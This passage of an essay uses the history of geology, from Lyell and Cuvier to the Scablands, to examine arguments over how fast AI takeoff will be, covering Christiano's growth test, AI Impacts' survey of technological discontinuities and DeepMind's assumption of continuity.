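# What geology and paleobiology can teach about arguments over the speed of AI takeoff

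## What geologists disputed and what AI forecasters dispute

AI forecasters disagree about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some expect progress to follow the smooth curves that researchers have plotted so far, while others expect a jump that those curves don't predict. Geologists had a similar argument in the nineteenth century. They asked whether the changes visible today, such as rivers cutting valleys and silt settling on the sea floor, can explain mountain ranges and extinctions, or whether the Earth has gone through upheavals more violent than anything people have witnessed. Paleontologists took up a related question in the 1970s with punctuated equilibrium, the theory that most species change little for long periods and change mainly in geologically brief episodes.

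Geologists and AI forecasters both observe a process for a short time and try to infer how fast it runs outside that period, whether in the past or in the future. Geologists have worked on this problem far longer, and they learned to distinguish several claims that had sounded like one.

### From Hutton to Whewell

The Scottish naturalist James Hutton (1726–1797) described the Earth as a machine that renews itself. Water wears the land down, the debris hardens into rock under the sea, and heat lifts the rock up again. Hutton saw in this cycle "no vestige of a beginning" and no prospect of an end. The French anatomist Georges Cuvier studied the rocks around Paris, where marine beds alternate with freshwater ones and whole sets of fossil animals disappear from one level to the next. He concluded instead that sudden "revolutions" had wiped out earlier groups of animals. In Britain, William Buckland,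 Adam Sedgwick and Roderick Murchison also believed that geological change had at times been unusually violent.

Charles Lyell (1797–1875) took Hutton's side in *Principles of Geology*, published in three volumes from 1830 to 1833. In the subtitle, he proposed to explain the former changes of the Earth's surface by "causes now in operation". The book sold well, according to Rampino's *Reexamining Lyell's Laws*, and Chancellor's *Charles Lyell's Principles of Geology* counts it as a major influence on Charles Darwin during the voyage of the Beagle. Lyell allowed for isolated disasters on the scale of the great earthquakes that people have lived through, according to Romano's *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences* (2015). He opposed the idea that much of the Earth's change had happened in short, global convulsions.

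William Whewell (1794–1866), a Cambridge polymath who served as president of the Geological Society of London (Dresow 2023), named the two camps in an anonymous 1832 review of Lyell's second volume. He asked whether geological changes had been uniform in intensity "on a long average", or whether "epochs of paroxysmal and catastrophic action" had broken up periods of comparative calm. He expected the question to divide geologists into "the Uniformitarians and the Catastrophists". The word "uniformitarian" began as a label for a belief about rates. The phrase "on a long average" allows those rates to vary a good deal from one century to the next, and it leaves open how long the average has to be.

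### Four claims under one word

The word soon came to cover everything Lyell believed. In 1972 the historian Martin Rudwick sorted the contents of the *Principles* into four separate claims, and the American paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould adopted the list in 1987. Uniformity of law is the assumption that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places. Uniformity of process is the assumption that the kinds of cause now at work also worked in the past; actualism, in its older sense, is the practice of explaining past change by such causes. Uniformity of rate, also known as gradualism, is the claim that processes have always worked at about their present speed and strength. Uniformity of state, the boldest of the four, is the claim that the Earth has no overall direction of change and has always had much the same general character as it does now. Lyell applied this even to living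 things, and for decades denied that the fossil record shows any progression.

A geologist can accept some of these and reject others. For example, someone may believe that volcanoes have always obeyed the same physics and worked in the same way, but that eruptions were once far larger. That person accepts uniformity of law and process but rejects uniformity of rate. A planet that loses heat at a steady pace has a uniform rate, but its state changes as it cools.

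In his 1965 paper *Is uniformitarianism necessary?*, Gould had drawn a simpler distinction. He used "methodological uniformitarianism" for the assumption that natural laws do not vary in space and time, and "substantive uniformitarianism" for the testable theory that rates or material conditions have stayed uniform. He thought the evidence had refuted the substantive theory, and that geologists who assumed it in advance had kept themselves from framing rival hypotheses. The methodological assumption was sound, but every empirical science makes it, so affirming it for geology only affirms that geology is a science, which Gould thought was no longer necessary.

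The table sets the four claims beside Gould's two terms, with the standing that Romano gives each claim in present-day Earth science.

| Claim | What it asserts | Gould's 1965 term | Standing, according to Romano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity of law | The laws of nature are the same at all times and places | Methodological uniformitarianism | All sciences assume it |
| Uniformity of process | The kinds of cause at work today also produced past changes | No separate term | Holds for some processes and some stages of Earth's history |
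| Uniformity of rate | Processes have always worked at about their present speed and strength | Substantive uniformitarianism | False |
| Uniformity of state | Earth's history has no overall direction | No separate term | False |

The verdict on process is qualified because of what the paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson called configurational causes. The same factors, arranged differently, can produce different processes and products. When free oxygen became abundant in the atmosphere, the laws of chemistry stayed the same, but minerals on the surface reacted differently. A cause that nobody can observe today may therefore be an ordinary one that acted in conditions that no longer exist.

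Earlier geologists had partly anticipated Gould's distinction. Sedgwick objected in 1831 that constant laws do not entail constant rates, and the English geologist Joseph Prestwich wrote in 1895 that volcanic action shows uniformity "of kind or law" but not of degree. In 1987 Gould also accused Lyell of having "pulled a fast one" by putting the claims under one name, so that readers who accepted the method felt bound to accept the theory of rates as well.

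Romano blames much of the long dispute over uniformitarianism on "semantic chaos", and lists more than ten qualified versions of the term in use, from "ecological" to "taxonomic" uniformitarianism. Dresow (2023), in *Uniformitarianism Re-Examined, or the Present is the Key to the Past*, disagrees, and traces the debates to legitimate differences over substantive questions. The history supports Dresow. Murchison agreed with Lyell that natural laws were constant and that geologists should reason from the present to the past, but still disagreed with him about how intense past geological processes had been. Defining the term would not have settled that disagreement, which took evidence about particular rocks to resolve.

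### Lyell's eclipse and return

*Lyell, interrupted* (Dresow 2026) gives reasons to doubt most of the familiar story about Lyell and the catastrophists. In that story, Lyell beat the catastrophists in the 1830s, and geologists explained the past by slow and steady change until a new generation brought catastrophes back in the 1970s and 1980s. Rampino's essay, for example, presents periodic catastrophes as a challenge to "long-standing dogmas" that go back to Lyell.

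Lyell's better-informed readers distinguished his method, which they endorsed, from his theory of uniform intensity, which they rejected. By the time Lyell died, the debate between catastrophists and uniformitarians had largely ended, and the leading theorists were borrowing from both schools. The biologist T. H. Huxley, addressing the Geological Society in 1869, declined to rank one above the other. He said that catastrophists relied on nearly unlimited force and uniformitarians on practically unlimited time. He saw "no necessary theoretical antagonism" between them and looked forward to a third school, which he called evolutionism, that would work out the Earth's history from the known properties of its matter.

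Mountains also posed a problem for Lyell's geology, which relied on vertical movements of the crust and on molten rock pushing up from below. In the Alps, geologists found huge sheets of rock that had traveled sideways and come to rest on top of one another, which Lyell's scheme did little to explain. Eduard Suess, the foremost theorist of the period after Lyell, widened the idea of uniform change to include massive floods and crustal movements that nobody can observe today. In the United States, Thomas Chamberlin taught that a contracting Earth goes through periodic bouts of deformation, and after about 1910 this was the dominant idea in American geology. Chamberlin once called himself a "qualified uniformitarian", though the label overstated his commitment to uniformity. Joseph Barrell wrote in 1917 that uniformitarianism supplied only a "datum plane", a level from which to measure the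 swings in each factor. Edward Berry, who still believed that physical conditions had always changed slowly, complained in 1929 that a single protest could hardly shake a tradition as firm as Chamberlin's.

Dresow dates Lyell's return to favor from the 1940s and links it to a change in the meaning of "uniformitarianism." The word came to stand for the invariance of natural law only in the twentieth century. Nobody used it that way in Lyell's day, because practically everyone believed that natural laws don't change.

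Dresow's evidence is strongest for America and continental Europe, and he allows that Lyell's school did better in Britain. Even so, professional opinion changed more than once, influenced by the problems geologists were working on as well as by the evidence. AI forecasters who trust smooth trends therefore cannot cite geology as a science in which gradualism simply defeated catastrophism, nor can those who expect a jump cite it as one that finally abandoned a century and a half of gradualist dogma.

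### Takeoff, and the difference between fast and discontinuous

The AI dispute is much more recent. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI takeoff on a blog. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, recalls that Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, while Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), took over the gradual side with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

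AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, loosely describes takeoff as AI's growth from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days.

CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, separates the speed of takeoff from its continuity, meaning whether capabilities improve along a predictable path or in unexpected jumps. A very rapid rise can be continuous if each step follows from the last. The standard example is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. AI Impacts observes that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step comes only a little faster than the one before, although people living through it might find it hard to see the difference.

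Forecasters have made this harder by saying "slow" when they mean "smooth". In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon complains that newcomers think "slow" means there will be more time. A smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time. If useful AI arrives in stages, people can use each stage to help build the next, whereas a sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody seriously applied AI to AI research until near the end. Raemon would prefer the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

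Christiano tried to replace the adjectives with a test. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows roughly 2.8 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include growth several times faster than today's, which would serve as a warning of the still faster growth to follow.

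Anyone with output statistics could apply the test, which is its great merit. It measures the economy, however, and progress in AI can be gradual without the economy showing it. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point with a picture of AI as a small but quickly growing part of total output. A little arithmetic bears it out. Let *A* be the output that AI produces and *R* everything else, and suppose that *A* grows exactly fourfold every year, with no jump anywhere, while *R* grows by 3 percent. The first one-year doubling of the total begins when

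4*A* + 1.03*R* = 2(*A* + *R*),

that is, when *A* reaches about 0.49 of *R*. Over the four years up to that moment total output has risen by only about 67 percent. No four-year doubling has come first, and the takeoff counts as fast. If *A* grows threefold a year instead, total output more than doubles in the preceding four years and the takeoff counts as slow. Both curves for AI are perfectly smooth. The example is crude, since real AI would also speed up the rest of the economy, but it shows that Christiano's test measures how steep the rise is and cannot by itself detect a jump.

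For jumps AI Impacts has a different yardstick. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the group speaks of a discontinuity when one advance pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect. It gives the size in years: how long progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same improvement. For a trend that rises in a straight line this comes to

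size in years = (new level − level expected from the trend) ÷ (past progress per year).

Chess programs made such a jump in 2007, worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a moderate discontinuity as a jump worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, a large one as worth at least 100 years, and a "robust" one as a clear departure from the past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* lists ten events in the history of technology that qualify as both large and robust. The researchers looked for promising cases, so these ten show that such events happen but are weak evidence of how often.

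An advance of 20 points equals ten years of past progress on a measure that had been rising by two points a year, but only two years on a measure that had been rising by ten. An advance therefore has to be much larger to count as a large discontinuity in a field that already moves quickly. The size of a discontinuity also depends on which curve someone extends, and AI Impacts says openly that it uses judgment to choose one. The group excludes the first item of any new kind because such cases are uninteresting. For example, the first scooter of a given brand took the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of past progress.

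### Three measures of AI progress

World output responds late to AI, so forecasters who want to detect a change in the trend early look at the AI systems themselves. Three measures of these systems matter most.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which developers adjust a model until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the fragment that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If the model always gave the right fragment a 10% chance, the loss would be about 2.3. Raising that chance to 20% would lower the loss to about 1.6. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to relate a model's prediction error, usually measured by this loss, to the model's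 size or the computing power or data used to train it.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs. To estimate it, evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the system on the same tasks, and fit a curve of its success rate against task length. A system with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes itself. The same system has a shorter horizon if evaluators require 80 percent success.

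The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to measure general ability with a single score. Individual benchmarks, the field's standard tests, are useful only for a short time, because early AI systems score near zero on a hard one and later systems bunch together near the maximum. Epoch AI, a research organization, therefore fits one statistical model to results from many benchmarks, estimating each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. AI systems tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, much as geologists link rock sections from separate quarries by the beds they share. The zero point and unit are set by convention, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

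### Gradualists and catastrophists

In late 2021 Yudkowsky, Christiano and several others, including Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Jaan Tallinn, argued about takeoff at length in online chats. They called the two sides "gradualist" and "catastrophist". The second term was Whewell's, from 1832. A summary written in 2022 kept both labels.

The terms "gradualist" and "catastrophist" fit the AI debate less well than they seem to. An AI gradualist in Christiano's sense expects economic growth to climb from about 3 percent a year through 19 percent to 100 percent. This contradicts uniformity of rate, since a strict follower of Lyell would have to forecast 3 percent forever. The AI gradualist assumes only that the rate will change by visible degrees. The catastrophists also differ, since Cuvier thought there had been several revolutions with quiet periods between them, whereas Yudkowsky expects one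 transition. In the AI debate, "catastrophist" also refers to how abrupt the takeoff is, not how badly it ends, so someone can expect a smooth takeoff that ends in disaster.

Detailed comparisons between the two disputes seem to be rare, so most of the parallels have to be inferred from two literatures that developed separately. The risk is that, with enough analogies to choose from, anyone can find one that supports their view. People in the AI debate call this exchange of analogies "reference class tennis". As Alexander explains, one side says that AI is like the Industrial Revolution and therefore slow, and the other says that it is like the nuclear bomb and therefore fast. Facts about the Earth's history are not evidence about the speed of AI, but geologists have long practice in telling a real change of rate from a flaw in the record, and their methods may help forecasters interpret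 the record of AI progress.

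## The case for trusting present rates

Lyell believed that geologists had imagined violent upheavals largely because they gave the Earth too little time, which he blamed in *Principles* on "prepossessions" about the length of the past. Someone who thinks the world is a few thousand years old can explain every mountain range only by assuming causes stronger than any now at work.

He illustrated this with earthquakes in Chile, where one shock may raise a hundred miles of coast by about five feet. Two thousand such shocks could produce a mountain chain a hundred miles long and ten thousand feet high. At one per century, they would take 200,000 years, and Chileans would notice nothing unusual. If all two thousand struck within a single century, hardly any animals or plants would survive. The mountains would be about as high in either case, so their size alone is not evidence that they rose in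 a sudden catastrophe.

Lyell also warned that a gap in the evidence can look like a sudden change. He imagined two buried cities near Vesuvius, one above the other, with Greek inscriptions in the lower city and Italian ones in the upper. An antiquary might conclude that the local people had switched abruptly from Greek to Italian. Finding a third city between the two, with Roman inscriptions, would correct the mistake. Sediment likewise preserves animals only at some times and places. Two neighboring beds may hold quite different fossils because nothing settled there during the long period in between. Lyell similarly argued that ancient eruptions seemed to differ in kind from modern ones partly because geologists were comparing eruptions under the sea with eruptions on land, although both kinds go on at the same time.

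Lyell also objected to explaining valleys by forces that nobody has seen. A geologist who does this can give the force whatever strength the valley requires, and no measurement of a river or an earthquake will count against it. Lyell thought no dogma was more likely "to foster indolence, and to blunt the keen edge of curiosity". A geologist who relies on present causes has to measure them, and may find that they are too weak to explain the valley. This is a good reason to try present causes first, though it doesn't show that they will be enough.

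### Mount Etna

Lyell applied this reasoning to Etna, a volcano in Sicily. He began with recorded eruptions. Each one spread lava or cinders over part of the mountain, and some built small cones on its sides, which later flows buried. Lyell noted that lava had almost submerged one of these cones, Monte Nero, in 1766, and that in 1669 a stream had run into the crater of another, Monte Capreolo, and nearly filled it.

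The eruptions of recorded history account for only an insignificant part of Etna's bulk, so Lyell needed to see inside the mountain. On the eastern side, a deep valley called the Val del Bove cuts into the cone. Its cliffs consist of sheets of lava alternating with beds of sand and cinders, the same materials that modern eruptions leave behind. In the third volume of *Principles of Geology*, Lyell argued that an equally deep cavity on any other side of Etna would expose the same structure. He concluded that ordinary eruptions had built the whole mountain.

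Lyell next asked how long Etna had taken to form. The mountain measures about ninety miles around its base. If a lava flow is a mile wide where it stops, it takes ninety flows to raise the foot of the mountain by the thickness of one. If one such flow reached the foot every ten years, a single layer would take 900 years. Lyell also knew of no historical record suggesting that Etna's height had materially changed. The mountain therefore had to be extremely old by human standards.

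Finally, he compared that age with the age of the rocks nearby. According to the Linda Hall Library, Lyell found a layer of limestone running beneath Etna in which 95 percent of the fossils belonged to living species. Since species die out and new ones replace them, such a high share meant that the limestone was geologically recent, and the volcano on top of it more recent still. If ordinary eruptions had built Etna so late in the Earth's history, then they and other slow causes had vastly more time to act before that.

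Lyell admitted that no exposed section showed the oldest, central part of the cone resting on the young limestone, so part of Etna might have been older than the limestone. He replied that beds of the same age elsewhere in Sicily had since risen two or three thousand feet above the sea, and that a volcano could have grown in the time this took. That answer assumes the land rose slowly, which a catastrophist would have disputed.

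Lyell was also careful about dates. He compared a volcano to a tree, which adds a new layer of wood around the old ones every year. The botanist Michel Adanson had estimated that one African baobab was 5,150 years old by cutting into it, counting 300 rings, measuring their thickness and applying an average rate of growth. Lyell declined to estimate Etna's age this way, because its layers differ in size and do not form every year. Ischia, a volcanic island near Naples, had rested for about seventeen centuries between eruptions, while Jorullo in Mexico had thrown up a considerable mountain at once. Until geologists knew the average intensity of volcanic action, he wrote, they could not even approximate Etna's age. The cliffs of the Val del Bove were therefore much stronger evidence that eruptions had built Etna than of how often they occurred.

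The French geologist Léonce Élie de Beaumont explained the same cliffs differently. Some of the lava sheets slope at 15 to 27 degrees, and Lyell reports that Élie de Beaumont thought lava could not have spread out in such sheets on ground so steep. He concluded that the beds had formed nearly flat and that a single sudden upheaval had tilted them afterward. Anyone could check the premise, since lava still runs down Etna. Lyell's *On the Structure of Lavas Which Have Consolidated on Steep Slopes* (1858) described modern flows that had hardened on steep parts of the mountain, which undercut the main reason for believing in the upheaval. Lyell still accepted some uplift. Remains of species still living in the Mediterranean showed that the land at Etna's base had risen recently, and he thought it fair to infer that the core of the volcano had risen with it.

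### Christiano's argument from competition

AI gradualists cannot appeal to long ages, since they are forecasting a few years or decades. Christiano relies on competition instead. His argument has four premises:

1. Many developers are trying to build valuable AI, and they will invest heavily because they can see it coming.
2. For most things, a slightly worse version is easier to build than a good one.
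3. The slightly worse version is worth almost as much as the good one.
4. Developers at the frontier make the cheap improvements first, so they rarely leave a large and easy gain for later.

Christiano concludes that someone will build and use a slightly worse version of an AI before anyone builds the good one, so AI will have large effects on the world before it has overwhelming ones. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents this as partly common sense and partly a generalization from history, in which transformative inventions usually have meaningful precursors.

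The third premise is the most open to objection, because some things are worth little until they are complete. A bridge that reaches nine-tenths of the way across a river carries no traffic. Christiano's answer, in passages that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss at length, is that designers choose what to complete first. If the ability to handle any kind of task is very useful, they will build it in as early as they can, even if the system is slow or expensive, so the ability will first arrive in a weak form. He explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans along the same lines. AI developers optimize directly for usefulness, but evolution was not optimizing for animals that are useful in the way humans are, and features that nobody is optimizing can change very quickly once something starts to favor them.

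He applies the argument to AI systems that improve AI. Before any system is great at this, an earlier one will be mediocre at it. At some point AI will double the speed of the whole field of AI research, and it may double it again six months later and again three months after that. Years before a system could improve itself to an extreme level in a day, an earlier system would have been able to do so in a month, and it would have started the process.

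The main counterexample in the exchange was AlphaGo, DeepMind's AI program, which overtook the best human players of Go. Yudkowsky thought it had broken the trend. Christiano replied that this happens when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the records, and that even then the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He argued that nobody could repeat it in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to rise into the trillions.

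Christiano also named conditions under which he would expect a more abrupt takeoff. He would move toward Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people went for some time without using AI to speed up AI research, because they refused or were unable to, and then suddenly began. These conditions let people check his position in the way Lyell demanded for geological causes, because investment and the use of AI in research can be measured as they happen.

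### AI Impacts' survey of past technologies

If Christiano is right, large jumps should be rare in technologies that people are trying hard to improve. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the historical record. Its researchers collected inventions that might have caused one, drawing on their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions. For each invention they chose something to measure, such as the weight of cotton that one person could clean in a day, and gathered past figures. They then decided whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential, and measured each jump by the number of years that trend would have taken to produce it.

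In a worked example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Whether a jump also counted as robust was a subjective judgment.

The survey covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to at least ten years of earlier progress, and fifteen had at least one equal to a century or more. The researchers counted 88 jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events. The first nuclear weapons, for example, represented about seven thousand years of earlier progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable about two thousand years of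 progress in the speed of short messages.

As AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged, the researchers followed no formal procedure for choosing cases, and because they were looking for jumps they offer their results only as a loose upper bound. The survey yields several different base rates, depending on the question:

| Question about large, robust jumps | Result |
|---|---|
| What share of trends had at least one? | 32% |
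| What share of new data points in a trend were such jumps? | 1.4% |
| What share of a trend's total progress came from them? | 14% |
| How many did a trend have per year? | 0.001 |

At 0.001 per year, the chance of such a jump in a given decade is about 1 percent, but someone who asks whether AI will have one at any point in its history might start from as much as 32 percent. The smaller figures fit the dispute over takeoff better, because it concerns a particular period, around the time AI reaches human ability. However, most of the jumps came after 1800, while some of the trends go back thousands of years, so the yearly rate is probably too low for modern technology. Years are also a poor unit if AI produces a century of progress in a decade. The 14 percent figure avoids that problem because it is based on progress instead of time.

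A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 percent. It supposes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the figure to 8 percent. Rohin Shah argued in the 2021 discussions that the starting estimate for AI should be below 24 percent, perhaps as low as 5. He reasoned that AI rests on no newly discovered physics, that researchers had already worked on it for sixty years, and that a jump near human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point.

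AI Impacts starts from a low base rate and then asks whether anything about AI should raise it. One proposed reason is that developers can copy a finished AI system onto huge numbers of computers almost at once. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of all software, and that a new program normally replaces one that was only slightly worse. The group found none of the arguments it examined convincing, though it considered the matter open. Katja Grace, who collected the arguments, wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her, "so I am probably missing things".

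When the survey was finished two years later, Grace concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". She also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. AI Impacts presents this link as a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the highest temperature at which any known superconductor conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year before it jumped in 1987. AI Impacts puts the rate after the jump at 5.7 degrees a year. A forecaster who treated the jump as a one-off and went back to the old rate would have badly underestimated later progress.

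### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety also assumes gradual progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists "approximate continuity" among its assumptions. Under this assumption, general capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. If this is right, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of AI and prepare for the next few steps, rather than for arbitrarily powerful systems all at once. They can cope with surprises that are not too large, frequent or general.

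The assumption relates capabilities to research effort, not to calendar time. If AI systems begin to do the research themselves, capabilities could rise sharply within months while staying on trend relative to research effort. Shah and colleagues accept this, and expect that AI would then have to take on much of the safety work as well.

Shah and colleagues' theoretical argument starts from how thousands of researchers in a large field split a big problem into many smaller ones. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one can make up for a lack of progress on another, the total is a sum of many contributions, and lucky breaks tend to average out. With *n* independent contributions of equal size and variability, fluctuations in the total, relative to its size, shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. A field with a hundred such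 contributions would be ten times steadier than a field with one. The argument is weakest in assuming independence, since a new training method could speed up work on every problem at once. Shah and colleagues think such a method is unlikely to cause a large jump but do not rule it out.

People who trust present rates also cite studies of how well AI performance can be predicted. Owen (2024) found that researchers could predict scores on broad collections of tests for models trained with ten times more computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error rate across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Gadre's result is impressive, but Owen's supports continuity less than it may seem to, because a score forecast at 50 percent could turn out to be 30 or 70.

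Performance on individual tasks is less predictable than average performance, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing at random to more than 90 percent correct in one step. GPT-3 did so on a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 on a test that its designers had chosen because language models did badly on it. Both steps involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power, which developers rarely make between one model and the next. Some smaller jumps may only reflect how researchers score the tests.

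These measurements are direct evidence about AI, unlike most of AI Impacts' survey. But the DeepMind researchers rely on AI Impacts for the claim that jumps are rare in technology generally, so the two sources don't independently confirm it. The researchers also describe how a jump could happen without a new model. Someone outside the laboratory might discover a cheap technique that greatly improves the performance of AI systems already in public use, and millions of users would gain the new capability before anyone had tested it for safety.

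### Whether past technologies resemble AI

Yudkowsky objects that gradualists treat smooth progress as the default and then find a reason to set aside each exception. The surveyed trends include ship sizes, bridge spans and building heights, and it is not obvious why any of these should be evidence of how machine intelligence will develop.

Gradualists can reply that the choice of cases should, if anything, exaggerate the danger of a jump, because the researchers went looking for jumps. The jumps were also concentrated in measures that capture only part of what people wanted. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. In the First World War the German army built the Paris Gun, which fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was around one mile,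 but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. Both set records on one measure without being especially useful. AI developers compete over general usefulness, which is much harder to raise by sacrificing other qualities. The survey also included two trends from AI itself, in chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump as large as ten years of progress at the previous rate.

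This reply is reasonable, but gradualists need more evidence for it. The evidence covers only two AI trends, and the one for image recognition rests on about two years of earlier results. More seriously, AI Impacts left open whether trends jump less often when people put more effort into them. Christiano and the DeepMind researchers both rely on this being true. Nuclear weapons look like a counterexample, since the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Christiano could answer that the money arrived suddenly, which is one of the conditions in which he expects a jump.

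Several of the other jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Airplanes became faster year after year from 1903, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly the whole way without stopping, about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Someone tracking the speed and range of airplanes could have seen this coming, though it would have astonished anyone who tracked only ships. AI Impacts makes the same point about the first intercontinental missiles. Gradualists can therefore argue that present rates were a good guide even here, if forecasters tracked the right quantity, though in AI nobody can be sure in advance which quantity that is.

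### The glacial theory

The other objection comes from Lyell's own school. In 1837 the Swiss naturalist Louis Agassiz proposed that ice had once covered much of Europe. He argued that vanished glaciers had left the scratched bedrock, ridges of rubble, and boulders unlike any nearby rock that are found across northern Europe. Buckland took up the theory and in 1840 showed Lyell glacial ridges close to the Lyell family home in Scotland. Lyell was persuaded, and read a paper on former Scottish glaciers to the Geological Society that same year. But he soon returned to his earlier explanation for most of the evidence, which was that the sea had covered the land and drifting icebergs had dropped the boulders. Sailors had seen icebergs carrying rocks, whereas nobody had seen an ice sheet in Britain. Most British geologists preferred the floating ice explanation until the 1860s, and the word "drift"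 for glacial deposits comes from it.

A gradualist would point out that the glacial theory was an argument from present causes. Agassiz and his Swiss predecessors had studied living glaciers in the Alps, seen them carry boulders and scratch rock, and recognized the same marks far from any ice. Later reports of Greenland's ice sheet strengthened the case by showing the process still at work on an enormous scale. Agassiz had also described the cold as a sudden catastrophe that destroyed living things across the globe, but geologists eventually accepted the ice without accepting that part. The theory also met resistance from outside Lyell's side, including from Murchison, who believed in violent upheavals and fought it for years.

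The reply defends actualism well, but it does not justify preferring causes that act at a familiar strength. Lyell could choose between two present-day causes, glaciers and icebergs, and favored icebergs because they required less change from the climate he knew. An AI forecaster faces a similar choice when two explanations fit the data and only one keeps the old trend intact. Lyell went back to icebergs even after he had seen the ridges. American geologists in the twentieth century were just as slow to accept that a huge flood had carved the Scablands of Washington State.

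## The case for expecting abrupt change

Catastrophists took much of their evidence from sharp boundaries in the rocks, such as the levels near Paris where Cuvier saw whole groups of fossil animals disappear. If the species in such a group had died out one at a time, their last remains should lie scattered through many beds. Cuvier concluded that a single event had wiped them out together, and he thought that new animals then moved in from regions the disaster had spared. He kept the Bible out of his scientific work, but Robert Jameson, who published his essay in English, added notes linking the most recent catastrophe to Noah's flood, and the theory took on a religious tone in Britain.

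Cuvier could not measure how much time had passed between neighboring beds, so he could not rule out Lyell's explanation that the sediment from a long period was missing. He also had no well-supported cause for the revolutions. Geologists had no such cause for the great break at the end of the Cretaceous period until 1980, when they found evidence of an asteroid impact.

Murchison shared Lyell's belief in constant laws, but in an 1854 passage quoted by Dresow, he saw evidence in the Earth's crust of "causes in action of much greater intensity" than any that people had experienced. Sedgwick had already explained how this could happen under constant laws. The laws act on materials that come together in changing combinations, and people have witnessed only some of those combinations. He thought that assuming nothing stronger had ever occurred would limit nature "by the poverty of our own knowledge".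 Huxley later compared the Earth to a clock. The pendulum swings evenly, but the same mechanism drives a hammer, and a clockmaker could make the hammer set off a barrel of gunpowder at irregular times.

This argument shows only that catastrophes are possible. Lyell's complaint still applied, since anyone can imagine a force strong enough to carve any valley. Catastrophists needed a landscape that ordinary causes could not explain, and a stronger cause that other geologists could check. They eventually found both in the Channeled Scablands of Washington State.

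### What Bretz found

Eastern Washington is a plateau of basalt, a dark volcanic rock, covered by a thick layer of windblown silt. Within an area of about 30,000 square kilometers, long tracts have lost their silt, and the exposed rock forms a maze of dry canyons, basins and waterfalls. Early twentieth-century geologists generally thought that a glacier had blocked the Columbia River and forced it across the plateau, where it cut the largest canyon, the Grand Coulee.

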